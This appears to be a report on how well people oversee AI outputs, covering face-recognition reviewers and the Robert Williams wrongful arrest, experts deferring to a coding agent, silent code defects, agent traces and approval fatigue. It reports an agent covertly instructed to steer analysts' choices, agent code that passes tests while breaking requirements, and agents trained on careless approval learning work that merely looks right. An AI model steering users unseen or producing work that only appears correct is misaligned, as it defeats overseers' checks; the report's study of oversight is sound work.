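The reviewer, usually a police analyst, has to pick the suspect's face from the list of candidates or decide that it is not there. Only one person on the list can be the suspect, so almost all the candidates are wrong, and all of them are wrong if the database has no photo of the suspect. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) describes a Detroit search that returned 73 candidates from a database of arrest photos, although nobody knew whether Michigan police had ever arrested the real suspect.

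Wrong candidates are hard to reject because the software selected them for their resemblance to the suspect. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful analyst. An innocent man whom police found through a misread number plate would almost certainly not look that similar. But a database of five million people would contain about 50 such people, and a good search would put them near the top of the list.

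### Errors on candidate lists

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people check face-recognition matches. They used commercial software that searched more than a million Australian passport photos. Participants saw a photo above a list of eight similar faces and had 18 seconds to pick the same person or answer that the person was not there. Half the lists included an older photo of the person.

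| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 untrained people | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who check such lists at work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |
| Answering "not there" every time | 50% |

The passport officers did no better than untrained people, and both groups would have scored slightly higher by rejecting every list, although they would then have identified no one. The time limit probably didn't cause the low scores, since students in an earlier experiment without one did no better. The examiners overlooked the right face as often as everyone else, but they picked a wrong one much less often. Avoiding wrong picks is the more important skill in police work, because a wrong pick can lead to an arrest.

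In older research, which used photos taken on the same day, people made errors on about 30% of line-ups of ten faces. Ageing makes a face harder to match, but it cannot explain why people also did badly when the software's list did not include the person. White and colleagues think those errors happened because the software selects lookalikes.

### When the software announces a match

Some systems compare two photos, as at an automatic passport gate, and report whether they match. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment on this simpler task, in which labels from a fictitious algorithm were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and undecided for the rest. People were less accurate when the label was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase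 the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdicts influenced people more when masks made the faces harder to compare.

People also reject correct verdicts. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used a real system that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs of faces, and told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Every override was therefore an error, yet no participant scored perfectly. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Those who saw a similarity score were equally accurate but did not show the shift towards "match".

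Mueller and colleagues also describe work by Carragher and Hancock, who told people exactly how accurate a system was. Most people did better with its help, but on average they did far worse than the system alone, because they missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions. Pairs that were difficult for the algorithm also tended to be difficult for people, which limits how many of its errors they can be expected to catch.

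An analyst who picks a face from a candidate list declares a match and passes that verdict to a colleague or detective. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that a verdict influenced 376 volunteers whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's decision may therefore be less of a check than one who does not.

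### Testing the reviewers

CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a University of Colorado study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test. The researchers compared people's judgements of facial similarity with those of six algorithms. The algorithms' judgements were closest to those of the highest scorers. David Dobolyi, who led the study, argues that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are, just as they would with an algorithm.

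People who are good at recognising faces would probably reject fewer of an algorithm's correct matches than an average person would, but they might not catch more of its errors. If they judge similarity much as the algorithm does, the same lookalikes might fool both.

Tested ability is still a better guide than experience. In the study by White and colleagues, passport staff scored from 20% to 85% on a test of 180 lists, where chance would account for only about four points of variation. Years in the job made no difference, much as with radiologists using AI. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had found similarly large differences among officers comparing photos with people standing in front of them.

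Job title predicted accuracy better than years of service did, with examiners scoring about 20 points higher than the other officers. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer would still beat a randomly chosen examiner nearly one time in five, and the best quarter of the officers would average about 67% on a second test, close to the examiners' 69%. An agency could gain almost as much by testing its existing staff and choosing the top scorers as by using specialists, although either group would still get about a third of the lists wrong. These estimates are rough because there were only seven examiners.

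A police force that tests its reviewers should count wrong picks separately, because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish missing a suspect from accusing an innocent person. The test should also include faces that algorithms get wrong. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes a test built from the images that were hardest for algorithms to classify, which comes closer to measuring what a reviewer can add.

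### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face-recognition match. His lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of how people reviewed the match.

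In March 2019 Detroit police sent three stills from the store's video to the Michigan State Police. The thief's face was in shadow, turned away from the camera and partly hidden by a baseball cap. An analyst ran one still through two algorithms, which searched about 49 million images and each returned 243 candidates. An old licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list, and he did not appear on the other. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photo, although it was in the database.

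In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the analyst testified that she knew Williams was missing from the second list but did not act on this, and that no protocol required her to check his other photos. She had compared the faces feature by feature and listed many similarities, including the position of the tips of the ears, but King notes that she had recorded the thief's ears, hairline, eyebrows and jawline as obstructed or not visible. Lookalikes share many features, so a long list of similarities is weak evidence that two photos show the same person.

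A more senior colleague then reviewed the match and approved it within four minutes. She received the analyst's report but not the candidate lists, so she could not see that the software had ranked eight photos above Williams's or that the other algorithm had left him out. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which is meant to be a stronger check than this one.

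The report warned Detroit police in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side of the case, the detective then put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor. She had not been in the store and had only watched the same video. Another detective had already told her that face recognition had found a match. She compared the six photos with a still she had brought along and picked Williams.

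| Who reviewed the match | What they had |
|---|---|
| State police analyst | The stills and both candidate lists |
| Senior colleague | The analyst's report, without the lists |
| Security contractor | The video, a still, six photos and word of a match |
| Prosecutor's office and magistrate | The detective's written request, without the video |

All the evidence against Williams came from the same footage. According to the complaint, the warrant request did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds but never viewed the line-up. The detective did not check where Williams had been at the time of the theft, when Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. Nor did he tell the magistrate that police had a number plate linked to the thief through other thefts, and that it had no connection to Williams.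 Williams's whereabouts and the number plate could have exposed the mistake because neither depended on anyone's face, just as the caller's account helped Allegheny's screeners resist faulty scores.

Police held Williams for about 30 hours. Days later, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

### Why the witness seemed to confirm the match

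A witness who picks the suspect from a line-up normally provides new evidence. How much depends on how often a witness would pick an innocent suspect:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent one).

Suppose the suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty (odds of 1 to 4) and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

| How police found the suspect | Witness picks an innocent suspect | Chance of guilt after a pick |
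|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to appearance | 6% | 71% |
| Face-recognition search | 40% | 27% |

The mechanism is real, although the figures are invented. An innocent person found by a face search resembles the culprit, while the other faces in the line-up may not. The ACLU's brief quotes Margaret Kovera, an expert on eyewitness evidence, who concluded that Williams was very probably a better match to the thief than anyone else in his line-up. A detective who overlooks this will treat the witness's pick as strong confirmation when it has hardly changed the odds that the suspect is guilty.

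The contractor's pick was even weaker evidence than an eyewitness's. An eyewitness can draw on a memory of the culprit, which the software didn't have, but the contractor was comparing Williams with the same footage. She was in effect repeating the analyst's check after learning its result.

Witnesses picked the software's candidate in all three wrongful arrests from face recognition known in Detroit when the ACLU filed its brief. Those arrested were Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when she was accused of carjacking. After Woodruff's case, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a line-up could taint the result.

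### What police changed

Detroit police had tightened their rules before arresting Williams. According to the ACLU complaint, a September 2019 policy required a second examiner to review matches and barred searches for non-violent thefts, but they did not apply it to matches they already had. The required second review did not prevent Woodruff's later arrest.

Fortune (2024) reports that in August 2023 the police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. The settlement of Williams's lawsuit went further than this requirement. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out the terms, which the court can enforce until June 2028. The city did not admit liability.

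- Police need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they show a witness that person's photo. A match and a line-up pick together are not enough for an arrest.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match.
- The report must describe any flaws in the image, give the date of the matched photo and list any other photos of the same person in the database.
- Officers may not tell a witness that face recognition produced the lead, and the person running the line-up must not know who the suspect is.

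Requiring independent evidence is probably the most useful, because the extra examiner still compares the same two faces. The details about other photos could also have helped in Williams's case by prompting someone to ask why his current licence had not matched.

It is unclear how well the new rules work. The settlement required Detroit to audit arrests that followed face-recognition leads between 2017 and 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any made without independent evidence. The audit was due around the end of 2024, but the city does not appear to have published the results. They would be a better guide than the known wrongful arrests to how often detectives failed to look for other evidence.

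CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen such arrests across the United States in recent years. The true number could be higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used face recognition. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation that found this failure was routine across more than 1,000 cases involving the technology. Nobody knows what share of wrong matches the police catch.

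Warnings alone have often failed to prevent wrongful arrests. According to the ACLU of Maryland, police in most of the known cases had received a notice that the match was not enough to identify someone. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail and alleges that North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Florida police treating candidate matches as grounds for arrest.

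Courts may give detectives a stronger reason to check. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective over an arrest allegedly based on a match alone (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage. The ruling means that a detective can be sued for accepting a wrong match without investigating further, whereas radiologists risk a lawsuit if they reject an AI's correct finding.

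## Analysts and programmers working with AI agents

An AI agent does the job itself instead of advising the person who does it. Given a goal, it plans the steps, carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and returns a finished product. Software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

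An agent's work is harder to review because the agent makes many choices on the way to a result, and a mistake can lie in a step that nobody looked at. The reviewer also lacks the understanding that people gain by doing the work themselves.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several points at which a person can step in: setting the goal, approving the plan, confirming a transaction, watching the agent work, interrupting it, inspecting the result and investigating afterwards. Some of these offer little control. If an agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the person is only being notified.

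### Advice set by a coin flip

Much expert work involves choices with more than one reasonable answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes these choices when an agent does the rest. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026).

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, a branch of statistics for working out cause and effect, used Claude Code to evaluate a farm-advice service for a fictional cooperative. About 40% of the members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by at least 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each analyst had to make.

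| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Farms' levels of productivity, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

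Both options were defensible in each case, but the first four decisions could each move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, describes hidden instructions that required the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

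On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been 50% whatever the analysts preferred, because the coin was as likely to land on their preferred option as on the other. The 86% includes some decisions that would have gone the same way regardless. Suppose that analysts followed the agent in a share s of decisions, whichever way the coin fell, and ignored it in the rest. The coin would match half of the rest by luck, so

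s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, which gives s = 0.72.

On this reckoning, the coin settled about 72% of the decisions. That equals the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report.

Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). That was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed.

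The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips that set the agent's views on the analytical decisions were enough alone to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who questioned only the recommendation would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence, which was on the choice of measures and methods.

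### Deference without error

The four outcomes in this report's first section do not apply to this trial because the agent's suggestions were defensible, which left no wrong outputs to catch. The 86% therefore measures deference, not overreliance. Deferring may even have been sensible, since the agent gave honest reasons, something had to break the tie, and an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting the suggestion.

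The analysts seldom reported this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, since someone asked to defend a statistical method will naturally talk about the method, not who suggested it. Still, a colleague reading these explanations would have little reason to suspect that an agent had shaped the analysis.

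Deference becomes more serious when many people use the same agent. If ten analysts with no preference between two options chose independently, they would all pick the same one about once in 500 times. If they all used an agent that favoured one option, and each followed it 86% of the time, all ten would choose that option more than one time in five, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, says the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus.

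Outside an experiment, an agent's preferences may push many users in the same direction because they are not assigned at random. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analyzed the same medical evidence differently depending on whether the task concerned a vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X". The vaccine results moved closer to the other two when the instructions specified which effect to estimate and which variables were measured after exposure. Users who know what analysis they want can therefore reduce the problem by specifying it at the start.

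Inspecting the final report is less likely to help. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that reached opposing conclusions from the same data. A majority of independent human experts approved 78% of the agents' reports, because each one could be methodologically sound on its own. The paper proposes running many agents on the same data to see where a reported result falls within the range of reasonable analyses. Turner's simpler suggestion is to instruct the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. IT之家 mentions that the researchers proposed either presenting the best case for both options or asking for the analyst's view first, which is a form of cognitive forcing (covered in the next section).

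The trial has some weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The cooperative was fictional, so analysts had less reason to defend their preferred method. The agent also had instructions to take sides, so the trial shows how strongly people respond to an agent's preference but not how often ordinary agents express one. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect analysts, although 50 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

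### Were the analyses better with the agent?

The researchers recruited 61 analysts, and 11 of them chose to work without the agent. Their results make the agent look valuable.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11 | 50 |
| Analyses with serious flaws in method or code | 55% | 6% |
| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |

The coin flips randomised the agent's preferences but not who used it. People who turn down a coding agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, motivation or familiarity with current tools, and any of these could affect the quality of their work. The 55% also represents only six people, so the true rate among such analysts could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

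If even part of the difference is real, the agent prevented clear mistakes while taking over many of the judgement calls. An employer might accept that for a routine report, but perhaps not for research meant to provide an independent second opinion.

Heavy delegation may also reduce quality. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and finished less as a result. Everyone who took the test had the agent, so these results are compatible with the trial's figures. Using an agent could improve the average analysis even if the people who delegate most check least.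 But participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may have been more common among heavy delegators because weaker analysts handed over more of the work.

### Code that passed its tests

Errors in computer code are easier to define than errors in judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment described the problem. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

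People readily noticed the visible defects, which the design almost guaranteed because nobody could submit code until it passed the checks. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The catch rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

One of the easier defects was in a program that added up a customer's bill. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A programmer could find it by reading the code closely, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero.

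Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each task with a silent defect.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a test. The most common failure was checking the code without testing anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, people only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its own code or made a similarly general check. Once people had evidence that exposed the defect, they usually fixed it, though in five cases they looked at the evidence and did not see the problem. The number of tests reviewers run would therefore be a poor measure of how many defects they catch, as is the number of overrides.

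People's confidence also revealed little about whether they had caught a silent defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed one. Time spent was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

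Programming skill appeared to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not clearly related to the catch rate.

Seeing the results of their first three tasks may also have helped participants. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did not check more often, but they recognised more of the defects. Some had become suspicious, including one who suspected "a trap in the questions". In ordinary work, where silent defects may be much rarer than one task in three, that suspicion would probably fade.

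Some evidence suggests that the effect of a visible failure on people's vigilance may fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result justifies a larger experiment but is not yet reliable.

The defects missed in the study show that a passing test can reassure people more than it should, much as the absence of a drug alert reassured the medical students described earlier. They do not show amplification, because the study had no group writing the code without an agent, and a programmer working alone might also forget to subtract refunds.

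### Reading a record of what the agent did

Many agents display a trace, a running record of their plans, actions and reasons. In principle, a reviewer can use it to find the step where something went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lets the user watch, take over or approve actions.

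In the first study, employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, these are the results after both person and agent had finished:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets | 10 of 12 |

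These figures show that many errors remained after the person's review, but they are not catch rates, because they include attempts where the agent made no mistake. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant read and believed this, but the browser showed only two. Participants also complained that the traces were long and repetitive, which made it hard to return to a task after doing something else.

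The second study tried three shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, more with a display of citations, and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But an agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step incorrectly, for example by looking up a ticket price on the official site as planned but reading the price for the wrong age group.

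For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People found errors faster with the new display (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 participants, a moderate improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected. Saving time without losing accuracy is still useful, but an overconfident reviewer is less likely to ask for a second check.

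A trace is also limited because it comes from the system under review, and better design cannot change that. Someone who reads only the trace is in a similar position to the second analyst in the Robert Williams case, who saw only her colleague's report. The participant could have gotten independent evidence by looking at the basket in the browser.

### Agents that correct each other

Agents working together can also catch one another's mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. Separate agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The experiments took more than 50 hours of active work.

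The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents. AI models then identified each correction and who had first caught the problem, and people checked samples of the results. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or agent, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input.

These figures do not show how many errors the scientist caught, because two agents can correct an error between themselves. They also do not show what share of all errors the team caught, because the messages reveal only errors that somebody eventually noticed. The arrangement resembles double reading of mammograms, except that agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

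### Approving actions one at a time

Some agents require a person's approval before they act. Magentic-UI, for example, requires it before any irreversible action. The person can then stop a mistake before it causes harm, but only if they read the approval request.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if one in 200 were harmful.

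In the same example, a user who catches 40% of the harmful requests prevents one harmful action for every 500 requests, which take about 83 minutes to read at ten seconds each. That time is well spent if the action would have deleted a company's customer records, but not if it would have misnamed a file. It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask for approval only when an action is serious or irreversible, although the Baltimore hospital that removed its weaker drug alerts found little sign that prescribers paid more attention to other kinds of alert.

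Agents can also work for longer without a person stepping in. Claude Code typically runs for about 45 seconds at a time, according to The Decoder, but between October 2025 and January 2026 its longest one in 1,000 runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people are likely to watch throughout. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that the developers it studied did little monitoring in real time. They did much of their oversight before the agent started, by configuring what it would do, and after it had finished.

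### Does using agents make people worse reviewers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument has three main steps. First, agents produce more information than people can follow, faster than they can read it, while those people are also trying to do their own work. Second, people who hand over their work lose the skills they need to check it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. Third, developers often train AI models on human feedback, so careless approval could teach future agents to produce work that merely looks right.

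The evidence for the first step is good. Participants struggled with Magentic-UI's traces, and programmers missed most silent defects even when they had only one short function to check. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests, but the code with silent defects passed its tests and was still wrong.

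The second step has much less support. If using agents eroded people's ability to check them, frequent users should have caught fewer silent defects than occasional users, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no such relationship. With 36 participants, the study could have missed one. Skilled programmers may also use agents more, which would hide a loss of skill. The fall in polyp detection among Polish endoscopists fits the argument but has several other possible explanations.

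In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) tested this more directly by following 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so the agents were probably not the cause. Developers who worked with agents tested their code slightly more, and their descriptions of proposed changes became 77% longer.

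This comparison is not conclusive. Developers in the other projects may have used AI without leaving a visible trace, in which case AI could have made reviewing laxer in both groups. Agents may also have written the longer descriptions, in which case the length is little evidence of the developers' own effort. Awan also measured how people reviewed code but not how many defects they missed.

None of these studies tested the third step. It is plausible because people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were often highly confident in defective code, and training an agent on such people's approval would reward the defects. Whether this happens depends on how much weight developers give users' approval compared with tests that can expose the defects.

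Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at important moments, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them ways to keep their skills. Friction alone may achieve little, since participants already did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks with silent defects. They needed to know what to check. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface could list the requirements that no test has covered, but someone still has to think of the charge and the matching refund. Advanced programmers were better at this than beginners, which is a reason for employers to keep people writing some code themselves even if agents turn out not to erode the skill.

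## Experiments on how advice is shown

Designers can choose whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after giving their own, whether reasons or a confidence figure accompany it, and how the software describes the answer's source. Employers can't change reviewers' skill as readily, since improving it takes time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People often accept advice because the adviser seems competent, without working through the case themselves. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this. The software might withhold its answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, impose a delay, or show the answer only on request. A reviewer who has already examined the evidence should find it easier to recognise a bad suggestion.

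In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published the first strong evidence that withholding AI advice at first can reduce overreliance. In their online experiment, 199 people chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals, some with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to decide first, wait or ask for the advice followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and withholding advice helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others.

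Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging first would help doctors cope with a malfunctioning AI. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's verdict before listening, while the other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

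The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its verdicts so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

In the last block, every AI verdict was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' accuracy equals their catch rate. It was 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first and 52% for those who judged first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but with 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance.

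The first answers of participants who judged before seeing the AI's verdict also provide an unaided baseline, which stayed about the same throughout. From the second block on, participants with the AI did worse than this baseline, which is amplification. In the first block, they scored 81% while the AI scored 90%, so they must have wrongly overridden between about 10% and 21% of its correct verdicts, depending on how often they caught its one error.

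Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Having participants judge first may have failed because they trusted the 96% figure more than themselves. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings, believes the AI is right about 96%, and assumes their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that only the AI is right is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the chance that only the doctor is right is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. The doctor should therefore expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements, so deferring to it is sensible.

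The number of disagreements should have worried this doctor. A 96% accurate AI would contradict the doctor about 22% of the time, while one that was always wrong would do so 80% of the time. Participants who judged first could see each disagreement, but the screen didn't show a count. They became less confident in their first answers even though those answers were no less accurate, which suggests that they blamed themselves.

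The AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems do when they malfunction. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong. A slower decline might be even harder to notice.

The order of the two opinions also made little difference to overall scores in a 2026 trial with a much better AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs.

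| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

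One reason may be that the AI's second opinion was not independent. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the software along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the AI's instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers. Software could avoid the problem by analysing the case before it receives the doctor's answers.

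The AI outscored the unaided doctors by 12 points, so a design that made them defer more would usually raise their scores. The trial had no planted errors, so it cannot show in which order doctors catch more mistakes. The two medical trials give hospitals little reason to expect that judging first will be enough to protect patients from a faulty AI, though it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

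### Explanations

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's reasons for its answers helps people catch its errors. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. They did better with its help, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

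An AI can usually give some reason for a wrong answer, and an explanation that readers do not check encourages them to accept the answer. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the same weakness.

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's suggestion against what they gain from checking. In their experiments, people had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's suggestion. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check. People had less reason to use the explanation when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow.

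Suppose, for example, that an adviser is wrong 5% of the time and each missed error adds an hour to the reviewer's work. Checking saves an average of three minutes per case, so a ten-minute check is not worth the reviewer's time. It becomes worthwhile if an explanation shortens it to one minute. An explanation that takes two minutes to read without shortening the check raises the total to twelve minutes.

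The citations given to the law students who reviewed default judgments probably shortened checking in this way. Medical explanations vary in how much they do so. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment on the format of such explanations, in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed real patients from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. In a task like this, an explanation that names a visible feature shows the radiologist where to look, while one that lists the typical signs of a disease may only make the diagnosis sound better supported.

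### Confidence cues that are wrong

A confidence cue shows reviewers how far to trust the advice. In a June 2026 trial of behavioural nudges, 72 physicians saw two such cues: a figure for the AI's accuracy and a traffic light derived from three other AI models.

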